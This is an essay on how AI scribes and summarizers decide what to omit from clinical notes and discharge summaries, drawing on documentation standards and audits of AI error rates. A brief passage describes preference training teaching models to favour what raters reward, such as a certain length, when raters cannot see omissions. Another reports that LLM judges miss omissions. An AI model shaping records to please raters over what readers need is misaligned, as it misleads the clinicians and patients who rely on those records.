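# How an AI Assistant Should Trade Brevity Against Completeness in Documents Others Will Rely On

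## What makes a document one that others rely on, and why do its gaps matter?

AI assistants now write many of the documents that people later treat as the account of what happened. They draft notes of medical consultations, summaries of hospital stays and minutes of meetings, and an assistant that carries out a task by itself usually writes the report on it too. These documents are far shorter than the material they are based on. Trading brevity against completeness means choosing how much to leave out, and what, when the people who will depend on the document cannot see that choice. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, because clinicians have long worked under documentation rules and researchers have studied AI-written medical notes more closely than other kinds.

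Suppose a patient sees her GP about a painful knee and mentions in passing that she gets breathless on the stairs. An AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, writes up the knee but leaves out the breathlessness. The GP skims the draft, sees nothing wrong and signs it. The practice deletes the recording. Four months later, a hospital doctor assessing her for knee surgery reads the note, finds no mention of her breathing, and does not order the heart tests he would otherwise have ordered.

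That case is invented. It expands on an example in *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026), which points out that if a note omits breathlessness, the next clinician may not know that anyone discussed it. Reported cases are less detailed. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) describes a summary that left out a consultant's instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication. The case comes from errors collected by Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog, so it shows that such omissions happen but not how often. Healthwatch England's own report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), says it is unclear whether scribes produce more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians writing their own notes.

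AI scribes are already in common use. About 40% of UK GPs say they have used one, according to the University of Edinburgh's Usher Institute, and Cullen (2026), in *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?*, cites a report that more than 40% of Australian doctors use them. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* says they turn speech into structured documents such as notes and letters. The software first transcribes the speech and identifies who said what. A large language model then writes the document. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. The review *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* explains that, when drafting, the system filters, condenses and weights the transcript and arranges it as a note.

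Either step can lose information, but only the second involves choosing what to leave out. *For the record*, a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, also distinguishes transcription, which requires fidelity to what people said, from deciding what a note can safely omit, which requires judgment. The software makes a first attempt at that judgment. The signer, the person who reviews the draft and takes responsibility for it, then accepts or corrects the software's choices.

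### Records and their sources

A record is a document that later readers treat as the account of what happened or was decided. The international records management standard ISO 15489-1, *Information and documentation* (2016), defines a record more exactly as information that a person or organisation creates, receives and keeps as evidence and as an asset, whether to meet legal obligations or in the course of business. A record can be in any format, so a chat answer can become one if someone pastes it into a patient's file.

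ISO says a record must have four characteristics to count as authoritative evidence. The last two are given below as the Digital Preservation Coalition summarizes them.

- **Authenticity.** The record is what it purports to be, and the stated author created or sent it at the stated time.
- **Reliability.** Readers can trust the contents as "a full and accurate representation" of the facts to which the record attests, and can depend on it in later work.
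- **Integrity.** The record is complete and unaltered, and any authorised additions are marked and traceable.
- **Useability.** People can locate, retrieve and present the record in good time.

The note about the knee does well on most of these. The GP signed it on the stated day, nobody has tampered with it, and the hospital doctor found it easily. It is also "complete", as integrity requires, if that means nothing has been lost since the GP signed it. It fails on reliability because it is not "full". But ISO requires a record to be full only about the facts to which it attests, and a consultation note does not attest to every remark made in the room. The general standard therefore rules out the gap in this note but does not specify which gaps a note may have.

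The source is the material from which someone makes a record, such as a conversation, a patient's chart, or an AI agent's activity log. AI scribes have made the boundary between source and record a practical matter, because the software may leave behind a full transcript or recording. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, an observation and interview study, calls for clearer policies on which of these is the official clinical record, since a court or complaints body could request the rest.

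A discharge summary, which tells later clinicians what happened during a hospital stay and what must follow, clearly shows how much shorter a record is than its source. Its main narrative, the hospital course, condenses notes written by many people. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) collected 5,000 admissions whose source notes contained 2.9 million sentences, or about 580 per admission. They had a language model compare each sentence with the hospital course that a clinician had written. Only 5.9% of the sentences appeared there directly. Another 30.5% related to something in the narrative but added a detail it lacked, and 63.5% had no counterpart. The model's labels agreed only moderately with those of clinicians, so these percentages are approximate. Still, competent human writers plainly leave out most of the source, so an omission is not in itself a fault.

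### Why a missing fact is harder to find than a false one

An omission is information in the source that the record's readers need but the record does not contain. A hallucination is a statement in the record that the source does not support. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same consultations through three commercial scribes. Two of the products hallucinated physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. On one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, and the note still included an examination section describing the rash.

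The two faults can share a cause. One patient in The Next Web's account learned that they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage, when the test result had read "null demyelination". The scribe had dropped one word, and the loss turned a true statement into a false diagnosis. (The article concludes that no hallucinated fact misled anybody. Yet another of its cases is a note in which a doctor tells a patient to continue taking Prozac, a drug the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed, and that fits the usual definition exactly.)

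Omissions are harder to check for than hallucinations. To find hallucinations, a reviewer looks in the source for support for each sentence of the record. To find omissions, the reviewer has to go through the whole source, decide which facts matter, and look for each of them in the record, so the work grows with the length of the source. For a hospital stay, that means checking hundreds of sentences against a short narrative. The difference is greater when the reviewer doesn't have the source. An examination in the note of a telephone call looks odd to anyone who knows it was a telephone call, but nothing in the note about the knee suggests that a fact is missing.

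Automated checkers have the same difficulty. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade or check another model's output. For scribe notes, it reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. Hospitals and vendors use these judges because people cannot review notes as fast as scribes produce them. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that the judges were much better at catching added or altered content than removed content. Their explanation is that an omission "leaves no text to point at", so a judge asked whether anything is missing has nothing to examine. Human reviewers may have less trouble with omissions. In an earlier experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reading notes with planted errors caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

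Because an omission involves both a need and an absence, finding one takes two separate judgments. Salience is how strongly a fact in the source belongs in the record. Coverage is whether, or how fully, the record contains it. Lin and colleagues give both a numerical form. For a source made up of sentences *S*, the salience of a sentence *s* is the probability, between 0 and 1, that a clinician who had the entire source would include its content in the summary. Its coverage by a summary *B* is 0 if the content is absent, 1 if the summary reflects it indirectly, and 2 if the summary states it. The candidate omissions are the sentences that rank among the *K* most salient and have a coverage of zero:

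$$O(B) = \mathrm{TopK}(S;\, \mathrm{salience}) \cap \{\, s \in S : \mathrm{coverage}(s, B) = 0 \,\}$$

The experiments used a *K* of 100. One example shows why both halves are necessary. A hospital course attributes a patient's symptoms to a probable flare of bronchiectasis, a chronic lung condition. It leaves out the line "All other systems reviewed and are negative", but this counts as an omission only if a later reader needs the line. A source sentence giving the history of the condition and three days of worsening breathlessness scores 1, because the summary includes the illness but not the timing.

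Neither quantity is as precise as the notation suggests. Salience depends on who is judging. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of the same details, the models agreed barely more than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.177, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, kappa was 0.662, although that comparison also used a different pair of models and more details. Lin and colleagues learn salience from what clinicians included in past summaries instead of asking a model to judge it, but a fact that clinicians habitually and wrongly leave out will then score low. That concern has some basis, since Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from public research collections and found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every one.

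Coverage is also hard to judge because notes often repeat the same fact. In the corrected notes that Fox and colleagues used to build their test, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. A finding can be missing from the examination section but still appear further down, in the doctor's overall impression. Whether that counts as an omission depends on which section the next reader looks at.

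### How a record differs from a chat answer

An assistant answering a question in chat also leaves things out, but this usually does little harm. The person knows why they asked, can ask again if it skips something, and can generally still consult the material the answer was based on.

The writer of a record often does not know who will read it. According to Sorin and Klang, a signed note can go to another clinician or feed into referrals, orders, billing codes, quality measures, disease registries and other AI tools. These readers need different things. A cardiologist reading the note years later may want a detail that is of no use to a billing department.

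Most readers also cannot ask a follow-up question. A hospital doctor could in principle telephone the GP, but the GP may have nothing to add. Titford (2026), a GP who used an AI scribe for five months, describes in *AI scribes, memory, and the future of general practice* how he saw patients for follow-up and realised he did not remember the consultation the scribe had documented. Editing the notes more actively did not help, and he stopped using the scribe. He is one doctor, though he says colleagues noticed the same thing. If this is common, doctors who sign AI-written notes may come to rely on them just as someone who was not at the consultation would.

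The source may be gone by then. NHS England advises that once a professional has signed off a summary as accurate and adequate, the organisation could delete the recording and transcript and keep only the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. The trade publication HTN (2026) reported this advice in March 2026. NHS England also offers clinicians model wording that tells patients the recording will be deleted once the clinician has checked the notes. Practice varies between vendors, according to research cited in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* mentions some good reasons for deletion, including data-protection rules that limit what organisations may store, the risk of a security breach, and legal exposure if a transcript differs from the final note. But a transcript that differs from the note is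 also the only thing that could reveal what the note left out.

Finally, later documents copy from records. Electronic health records already spread errors through copied and carried-forward text, and Sorin and Klang argue that scribes give errors another way to enter the record. An omission may gain credibility as it is copied, because two notes that don't mention breathlessness look like the findings of two doctors who each found none. How often this happens is not yet known. Sorin and Klang call for studies that would follow errors from the visit through later notes, referrals and orders, but do not report one.

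Assistants bring habits from chat to documents that others rely on. In preference training, people, or a second model trained on their judgments, compare or score a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model so that its answers score higher. The model can learn whatever the raters tend to favour, including a certain length. A rater who sees only the answer can't easily tell what it leaves out.

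### The two costs

Leaving a fact out can harm whoever later needs it. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research for the view that omissions can disrupt handoffs between clinicians, delay care and raise the risk of adverse events. Healthcare Dive describes one way this can happen, in which a scribe omits a drug the patient already takes and the patient later suffers an interaction with another drug.

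Every fact added to a record takes time to read, even for the many later readers who have no use for it, and makes the rest of the record harder to search. Clinicians use the term "note bloat" for the growth of notes through copied, templated or low-value text. A doctor with a few minutes before an appointment may skim past a drug allergy on the fourth page and prescribe as if it weren't recorded. Past some point, adding text to prevent omissions causes the harm it was meant to prevent.

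People notice excess length much more often than missing facts. Anyone who opens an overlong note can see that it is too long and complain to the deployer, the organisation that configured the assistant and put it to use. Few people, often only the patient, are in a position to complain about a missing fact. Healthwatch England warns that inaccuracies may stay in the record if the patient does not catch them. A deployer that adjusts its scribe in response to complaints will therefore tend to hear more about length than about omissions, whichever does more damage.

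## What do clinical documentation norms require, and what do they let a writer leave out?

A clinical note serves several purposes, which call for different lengths. *Effective record keeping*, advice from the MDU, a UK organisation that defends doctors against claims, lists three: to remind the writer what happened, to inform colleagues who see the patient later, and to provide evidence if anyone questions the care. *Advice to the Profession*, from Ontario's medical regulator, the CPSO, adds others, including billing, research, insurance claims and coroners' investigations. Patients increasingly read their notes too.

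A note can be shortest when it only has to remind its writer, because a few words can bring back a consultation to someone who was there (though perhaps not if software chose the words, as Titford found). A colleague taking over needs more background, but only where it affects what she does next. The need for legal evidence makes notes longer, because a doctor accused of never asking about chest pain will want proof that she asked. Billing also made notes longer in the United States for a quarter of a century. Writing for patients can lengthen or shorten a note, since the writer may add an explanation for them or take out a remark that might frighten them.

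### The problem-oriented record and SOAP

Much of the shape of a modern note comes from Lawrence Weed, an American physician. In the 1950s, according to Wise (2024), in *For Whom the Note Scrolls*, Weed was teaching at Yale and thought his residents' notes were chaotic. He set out an alternative in papers of 1964 and 1968. Notes of the time dealt with a patient's troubles in bulk, as *Problem-oriented documentation* explains, which made it hard to follow any one of them. Weed wanted the writer to list the patient's problems and document each one separately under four headings, now known as SOAP:

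- **Subjective:** what the patient reports.
- **Objective:** what the clinician observes or measures.
- **Assessment:** what the clinician thinks is going on.
- **Plan:** what happens next.

By 1973, 73% of US medical schools taught some form of the method. AI scribes now offer it too. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025) compared six products, all of which offered a SOAP template.

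Weed's method gives the writer a reason to include a fact if it bears on a listed problem, so much depends on which problems are listed. A GP who followed Weed strictly would have listed the breathlessness from the earlier example as a second problem with its own plan, even if the plan was only to ask again next time. If the GP had written up only the reason for the visit, the SOAP note could have been well organized and still have left out the breathlessness.

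SOAP also doesn't specify how much to write under each heading. Ha and colleagues drew on Canadian professional guidance to define a comprehensive note as one with "all relevant patient information", and a concise note as one that conveys everything essential without needless elaboration. Both definitions are sensible, but neither explains how to decide what is relevant, which is the hard part.

### Findings that matter because they are absent

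Some of the most useful facts in a note are pertinent negatives, which are symptoms or findings whose absence the writer records because it changes the likely diagnosis. *Enhancing mental health care* gives the example of a psychiatrist noting that a patient has no hallucinations. In a note about a swollen calf, "no toothache" isn't pertinent, but "no breathlessness" is, because a clot in the leg can travel to the lungs.

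If the note doesn't mention breathing, the next reader can't tell whether the patient denied being breathless, nobody asked, or the patient said yes and the writer forgot to record it. The Canadian Medical Protective Association, which defends doctors in legal cases, therefore lists pertinent negatives among the things notes generally contain. It also lists the presence or absence of red flags, which are signs of possible serious illness.

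A writer shortening a note can easily cut pertinent negatives by mistake, because they look like places where nothing happened. A blanket line such as "All other systems reviewed and are negative" is a poor substitute because it doesn't show which questions the clinician asked or why the answers mattered.

### What a discharge summary must contain

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, long required discharge summaries to include six components. *Primary Care Physicians' Perspectives on High-Quality Discharge Summaries* (Chatterton, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists them as the reason for hospitalization, significant findings, procedures and treatments, the patient's condition at discharge, instructions for the patient and family, and the attending physician's signature.

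That list has since changed. From 1 January 2026, the Joint Commission's *Prepublication Standards* (2025) require general hospitals to write a summary with the "outcome of hospitalization, disposition of case, and provisions for follow-up care", including any drugs dispensed or prescribed on discharge. Apart from the mention of drugs, this wording matches the federal rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020). The Joint Commission's *Accreditation 360* (2025) says that hospitals that complied before still comply. Read literally, though, the new wording would allow a less complete summary. The reason for admission and the findings must be somewhere in the patient's record, but the Joint Commission standard no longer lists them as parts of the summary.

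Writers did not always meet the old list. The Joint Commission's *Updated Accreditation Manual* (2025) reports that surveyors found 138 shortcomings under the discharge summary rule between May 2024 and May 2025, although that is a count, not a rate. *A retrospective analysis of discharge summaries from a tertiary care hospital* describes a 2008 audit in which writers most often left out the patient's condition at discharge, though 79–90% of summaries included it.

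The UK standard, *Transfer of Care*, is longer and grades its contents. It divides a discharge summary into 22 sections. The Professional Record Standards Body wrote it, and NHS England took it over in January 2026 and plans to review whether it is still needed.

| Status | Rule for the writer | Sections |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory (6) | Must include | Patient demographics; GP practice; diagnoses; clinical summary; allergies and adverse reactions; person completing the record |
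| Required (10) | Should include if available | Referrer; individual requirements; admission details; discharge details; legal information; safety alerts; patient and carer concerns; information and advice given; plan and requested actions; distribution list |
| Optional (6) | Local choice | Social context; research participation; procedures; investigation results; assessments; medications and medical devices |

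The placement of medications in the bottom row is odd, because one of the standard's stated benefits is the safe transfer of medication information, and the Joint Commission's shorter rule explicitly lists discharge drugs. The middle row creates a different problem, because a summary with no safety alerts could mean either that the hospital knew of no risks or that someone skipped the section. This is true even under the PRSB's general guidance, which is stricter than the table and says that the writer must include required information if it exists.

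The hospital course falls under "clinical summary", which the standard calls a brief description of the episode of care. So the writer gets the least guidance on the part of the document where there is most to leave out.

People who receive these summaries have more specific wishes. Chatterton and colleagues interviewed 20 primary care doctors in California, who wanted some parts longer and others shorter. They asked for a to-do list at the top, incidental findings that need follow-up, the reason for every medication change, and dates for courses of treatment. One described patients who were taking a thyroid drug at admission but not at discharge. These patients would say the hospital had told them to hold it, but they didn't know why.

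The same doctors wanted writers to cut plans that only make sense on a ward, such as when to transfuse, and day-by-day changes that no longer matter. A writer could say that the patient needed three litres of oxygen for pneumonia and needs none now, instead of tracing the change from two litres to three and back. One doctor blamed the excess on trainees who were so afraid of missing something that "they put everything in".

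Twenty doctors in one state are too few to show what every reader needs, but a larger comparison is consistent with what they said. *What makes a "successful" or "unsuccessful" discharge letter?* compared letters that GPs had judged successful with ones they had judged unsuccessful. The successful letters more often included a plan for the GP (69.7% versus 53.2%) and reasons for medication changes (32.1% versus 18.4%). Most of the successful letters still lacked the explanation that the Californian doctors asked for, so an assistant that imitates good letters will often leave it out too.

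Some evidence suggests that such gaps do harm. In *Hospital discharge documentation of a designated clinician for follow-up care*, nearly 20% of summaries for stroke and hip fracture patients going on to other care facilities named nobody responsible for follow-up. The patients whose summaries lacked a name were 60% more likely to be readmitted or die within 30 days. A disorganised discharge could cause both the omission and the bad outcome, so this doesn't show that naming someone would have prevented any readmissions or deaths.

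### The regulators' duties

Regulators of individual doctors set broader duties. In the UK, the General Medical Council's (GMC's) *Good medical practice* (2023), in force since January 2024, requires formal records to be "clear, accurate, contemporaneous and legible", as the MDU quotes it. That phrase omits "complete", but the GMC also lists what records should include. The 2019 list, reproduced by Health Education England, covers relevant clinical findings, decisions and who made them, information given to the patient, drugs and other treatment, and who made the record and when. The current edition has a similar list. The writer again has to judge what is "relevant".

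The College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario says a record should "tell the story" of the patient's care. It also describes a cumulative patient profile, which summarises essential information so that another professional can quickly understand the patient's health. A doctor with both can leave more out of the profile, because the full story is still in the record. A clinic that receives a discharge summary but cannot open the hospital's files has no fuller record to consult.

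### What happened when American payers counted

Under US billing guidelines from 1995 and 1997, the fee for a visit depended partly on how many elements of the history and physical examination the doctor had documented, so a note with more elements could support a higher fee whether or not the next reader wanted them. *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department* says these numerical standards encouraged copying and rote box-checking. The blanket line about other systems being negative suits such a rule because it takes a second to insert and covers many elements.

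*Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) examined nearly 3 million notes at one academic medical center. From 2009 to 2018, the median note grew from 401 words to 642, and the median share of text identical to the patient's previous note rose from 47.9% to 58.8%. Multiplying these medians gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests that repeated text grew from about 190 words to about 380 and new text from about 210 to 265, so that most of the added length was text the reader could already have seen.

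The billing rules can't be the whole explanation, because they were the same in 2009 as in 2018. Electronic records made it very easy to copy an old note or fill in a template, and the rules gave doctors a reason to do so. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) also cites sicker patients, higher volumes and more handoffs between shifts.

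The counting mostly stopped on 1 January 2021, when doctors could begin choosing the billing level for an outpatient visit by the complexity of their decision-making or the time they spent. *Outpatient Visit Current Procedural Terminology Code Level Selection Trends in Hand Surgery* quotes the new standard for documenting history and examination, which was only "as medically appropriate". Emergency departments followed in 2023, under a revision explicitly intended to reduce "note-bloat".

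If payment had been the main reason notes were long, they should have become shorter after the 2021 change. The best data are on documentation time, and they show only small reductions. *Physician Electronic Health Record Use* followed 18,392 physicians before and after the change. In the first period after it, documentation time per visit did not fall in any of the four specialties studied. By the later period it had fallen by 16.2 seconds in internal medicine, 13.8 in family medicine, 12.6 in cardiology and 6.6 in orthopedics. Family physicians averaged about 18 minutes in the electronic record, so their reduction was little more than 1% of that time. Documentation time had also been falling gradually before the rules changed.

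Writing time is a poor measure of note length, because a template can add a page almost instantly and a careful short note may take longer to write than a sloppy long one. These figures therefore don't show whether notes got shorter, and they give little reason to expect a dramatic change. The timing also makes the experiment harder to interpret, since the pandemic was under way and patients gained a new right to read their notes that April.

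I expect old habits to outlast the rule, because templates written for the old system still work after payers stop counting what a note contains. This matters to anyone who uses past records to teach software what to include in new ones. A salience score based on what clinicians used to include, like the one Lin and colleagues built, could reflect what payers used to reward.

### Patients as readers

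The open notes provision of the 21st Century Cures Act, a US federal law, took effect in April 2021 and gives patients fast and easy access to their records. Wise lists the benefits that studies have found, including better recall and understanding of treatment plans and more trust in the care team. Weed had described the record as communication between professionals and never discussed a patient reading it.

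Many doctors say they have changed how they write notes. In a Swedish survey that Wise cites, 67.7% of oncologists said they had become more restrictive about what they include. In a large US survey, 21% of specialists and 26% of primary care doctors had changed how they document differentials, the lists of diagnoses that could explain a patient's symptoms, and 22% of the physicians thought their notes had become less valuable to other clinicians. Wise says the motive is nearly always concern for the patient's feelings. But a doctor who leaves a suspicion of cancer out of the note to avoid causing alarm also keeps it from the next doctor who reads the note.

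These reports describe what doctors think they do. *Open notes sounds great, but will a provider's documentation change?* measured oncology notes before and after patients gained access and found that progress notes grew by about 500 characters, or five sentences, two of them in the assessment and plan. Initial notes did not change significantly in length. These measurements are compatible with the doctors' reports, because a doctor can add an explanation and remove a suspicion in the same note, and length alone wouldn't show both changes.

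Wise doubts that one document can serve everybody and suggests separate summaries for patients alongside the full clinical note. That would ease the demands on the note, but someone would have to write the summaries. Wise thinks AI could write them, but would keep it out of the note's assessment and plan, where doctors do their thinking.

### NYU Langone writes its own standard

When the New York health system NYU Langone set out to have a language model draft hospital courses, it first needed to tell the model what a good one was. William Small, who led the work, told Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* that the team searched the literature and "couldn't find a consensus definition". Eight physicians wrote one, which Small and colleagues call the 4Cs:

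- **Complete:** a thorough account of the patient's initial presentation, treatment in hospital and resolution at discharge.
- **Concise:** only relevant information, without unnecessary details.
- **Cohesive:** an easy-to-follow narrative that makes the clinical reasoning clear.
- **Confabulation-free:** accurate, with no hallucinations or erroneous entries.

Three attending physicians used the standard to rate 24 hospital courses. The reliability of their averaged ratings was 0.83 for completeness, 0.83 for conciseness and 0.76 for cohesiveness, where 1 means that all the variation in ratings comes from the documents rather than the raters. By the usual conversion, a single rater's reliability would be about 0.6 for completeness and conciseness and 0.5 for cohesiveness.

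The team then took 100 general medicine admissions and compared the hospital course written by each patient's physician with one drafted by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, models that are now several generations old. Residents had ten minutes with the chart and three minutes to improve each version, without knowing whether a physician or an AI had written it. They changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. Eight hospital doctors compared the edited pairs on a scale from −10 (physician version much better) to 10 (AI version much better).

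| Quality | Mean score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.00 | Yes |
| Concise | −1.02 | No |
| Cohesive | 0.70 | No |
| Confabulation-free | −0.98 | Yes |
| Sum of the four | 1.70 | No |

The AI versions were more complete and contained more errors, most of them minor, and the total score hides both differences. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports nearly the reverse at a Dutch hospital. Clinicians rated 292 pairs and found the AI versions less complete and more concise, with no difference in the total score. Two systems can therefore make opposite trade-offs and still score about the same overall as physicians, but the tools, instructions and patients all differed, so the contrast doesn't show which result is typical.

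"Complete" also has a limited meaning in the NYU results. Small and colleagues attribute the higher score to the AI versions' more consistent coverage of presentation, treatment and resolution. A doctor with ten minutes to review a chart can check whether the hospital course covers those three stages, but she is much less likely to notice that it omits a lung nodule that needs another scan in six months.

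## What do AI-written records leave out in practice?

Someone has to compare a record with its source to find the missing facts, because a completeness score doesn't identify them. Several research groups have done this for AI scribes. When people did the checking, omissions were usually the most common error. The published rates vary widely, partly because the researchers counted different things and applied different standards.

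### What human reviewers found

*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) tested two commercial scribes on scripts that a senior physician had edited from recordings of 11 real outpatient visits. A researcher playing the patient and a resident playing the doctor read each script aloud while a scribe listened. The residents then checked the 44 draft notes and found 127 errors across 31 of them. The products made about the same number of errors (66 and 61), but omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. The second product more often included irrelevant or misplaced text. One typical omission was in a note that left out which ear had been examined.

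Those residents had just read the script, so they had a good chance of remembering its contents. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, relied less on memory. They played recordings of 14 simulated visits to four commercial scribes and one free one, and graded the notes against a list of key facts two clinicians had drawn up for each case. On average, the notes omitted or misreported 26.3% of the key facts, and omissions made up 76.3% of the errors. Only 4.3% of the facts were missing or wrong in all five products' notes, while about 60% were correct in some products' notes but not in others'. Most of the facts that any one scribe missed were therefore recorded by at least one other.

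The free product wrote the shortest notes, averaging 271 words, while the others averaged between 446 and 516. It omitted 34.1% of the key facts, compared with 13.3% to 18.7% for the others. Brevity may explain some of that difference, but the free product also made more false statements, so it may have been a worse scribe overall.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked 31 physicians at UC Davis Health in California to assess AI-drafted notes from their own patient visits. The physicians said whether each draft left out anything they would have included if they had written it themselves. They reported omissions in 64 of 356 notes (18%) and hallucinations in 41 (11.5%). They thought most of the omissions posed little risk, but rated seven of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for severity. In one of the most serious cases, the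 draft didn't mention a CT scan that the clinician had discussed. The physicians typically reviewed the drafts about four hours after the visit, so they could have missed omissions of details they had also forgotten.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest published rates. Fifty doctors checked 450 AI-written notes sentence by sentence and found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes and omissions in 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. All seven authors were affiliated with Tortus AI, which sells AI scribes.

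These percentages look small partly because they are rates per sentence. The notes contained 12,999 sentences, or about 29 each, so a 1.47% hallucination rate means roughly four such sentences for every ten notes. The omission rate is a share of transcript sentences, and a transcript usually has more sentences than the note made from it, so the ratio of omissions to hallucinations was probably higher than the ratio of the two percentages.

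### The August 2026 census

In *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues used language models as the reviewers, which let them check far more notes. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes: 57 recordings of UK doctors with actors as patients, 45 simulated US clinic visits, and 40 scenarios the researchers wrote. One scribe produced two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565 notes.

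First, Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times to find as many possible errors as it could. In each of eleven passes it looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose or a missing fact, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors, then discarded the ones it considered unimportant, which left 5,898.

In the second step, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each read the full note and transcript, with instructions to refute a proposed error if refuting it was at all defensible. An error counted if both models kept it, and GPT-5.4 decided when they disagreed. Only 618 findings remained. They represent roughly 265 distinct errors, since different passes could find the same mistake.

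At least one finding survived in 177 of the notes (31.3%). Some of these findings were patient names, sexes and dates that the scribes had made up. The scribes had no patient record to take these details from, though in a hospital they might. Excluding these kinds of error lowers the figure to 24.8%. The rate also depends on the mix of consultations, since it was 43.4% for the UK recordings and under 20% for the scenarios the researchers wrote.

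Omissions made up only 23.1% of the surviving findings, behind wrong statements (33.5%) and additions (29.3%), and 15.4% of notes had at least one omission. This seems to contradict the human reviewers, who found that omissions were more than half of all errors. The second step probably explains the difference. Claude proposed 1,284 omissions, more than in any of its other targeted searches, but only 6.1% survived, compared with 24.6% of proposed fabrications. If omissions had survived as often as fabrications, they would have been the largest category. They probably survived less often because a model can check whether a drug's name appears in a transcript, but deciding whether a missing fact belonged in the note takes judgment, and there is nearly always a defensible argument that it didn't.

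Fox and colleagues also had a model examine 40 of the rejected omissions. In about two thirds, the panel had decided that the fact was immaterial or that this kind of note didn't need it. In another quarter, the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, and the panel accepted that as enough.

Two clinicians, one of them an author, checked samples without knowing what the panel had decided. They upheld 32 of the 33 sampled findings that the panel had kept, which suggests that the panel let few false alarms through. But they also judged all 13 sampled findings that the panel had rejected to be genuine errors. The samples are too small to tell whether the panel threw out many errors that a doctor would want fixed or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error.

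### How one instruction changed the error rate

Fox and colleagues then measured how much the results depended on the standard of review. They had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, with their 1,295 proposed errors, using the same transcripts and settings but a more lenient instruction. The new instruction was to keep an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if the error was minor or arguable.

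The model accepted 9.3% of the proposed errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. The share of notes with at least one accepted error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Changing the model had a smaller but still considerable effect. With the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in 54.8% of the same notes.

So the same notes can have an error rate of 28% or 97% depending on the standard used, and neither rate is the true one. A hospital looking for dangerous mistakes might prefer the strict standard, while a doctor who wants her notes to be right might prefer the lenient one. Every published rate depends on a choice like this, including rates from human reviewers, who seldom measure how much their own standard affects the result. Fox and colleagues cite one vendor's preprint in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI-written notes, while clinicians working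 unaided found errors in 6.2% of the same notes. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist, gives hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6% across the wider literature on medical summaries.

The scribes themselves differ. Biro and colleagues' reviewers applied one standard to two products and found omission shares of 83% and 54%. But a buyer can use two vendors' error rates to tell which product is better only if both vendors counted errors the same way.

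The published omission figures also use different units:

| Audit | Who judged what was missing | Unit | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Residents who had read the script aloud | Share of errors | 83% and 54% |
| Anderson and colleagues | Graders with a list of key facts | Share of errors | 76.3% |
| Fox and colleagues | Models told to refute | Share of errors | 23.1% |
| Taylor and colleagues | The physician who saw the patient | Share of notes | 18% |
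| Fox and colleagues | Models told to refute | Share of notes | 15.4% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Fifty doctors | Share of transcript sentences | 3.45% |

The first three rows are the easiest to misread, because a high omission share doesn't necessarily mean that much is missing. A scribe whose notes contained nothing false would have an omission share of 100%, however few facts it left out. The share of notes is more useful to a hospital, and the two available figures for it are close. That is mildly reassuring, but the researchers used different notes and very different standards, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

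Fox and colleagues did the study at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI output, so a finding that buyers should ask how vendors measure errors suits their business. They used none of Composo's products in the measurements, and they published their prompts and all 618 findings. But they did not name the scribes or release the notes, so nobody else can recheck the figures for each product.

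### Summaries of charts and hospital stays

An assistant's summary of a patient's chart can omit facts because the assistant never read them. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten physicians at UC San Diego Health on 147 summaries. The tool came from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, and ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4. It could handle only 8,192 tokens, the units of text a model processes, and one physician complained that it had summarized just two notes as a result. Reviewers classified 27 comments as concerning technical limits of this sort. Current models can take in far more text, so this cause should matter less now.

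Another 46 comments were about missing information, and only 5 were about hallucinations. Some of the missing facts were in notes the tool had summarized. For example, one summary left out that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant. The tool also used the same prompt for emergency physicians and primary care doctors, who look for different things in a chart. Physicians chose whether to comment, so these counts don't show what share of summaries had gaps.

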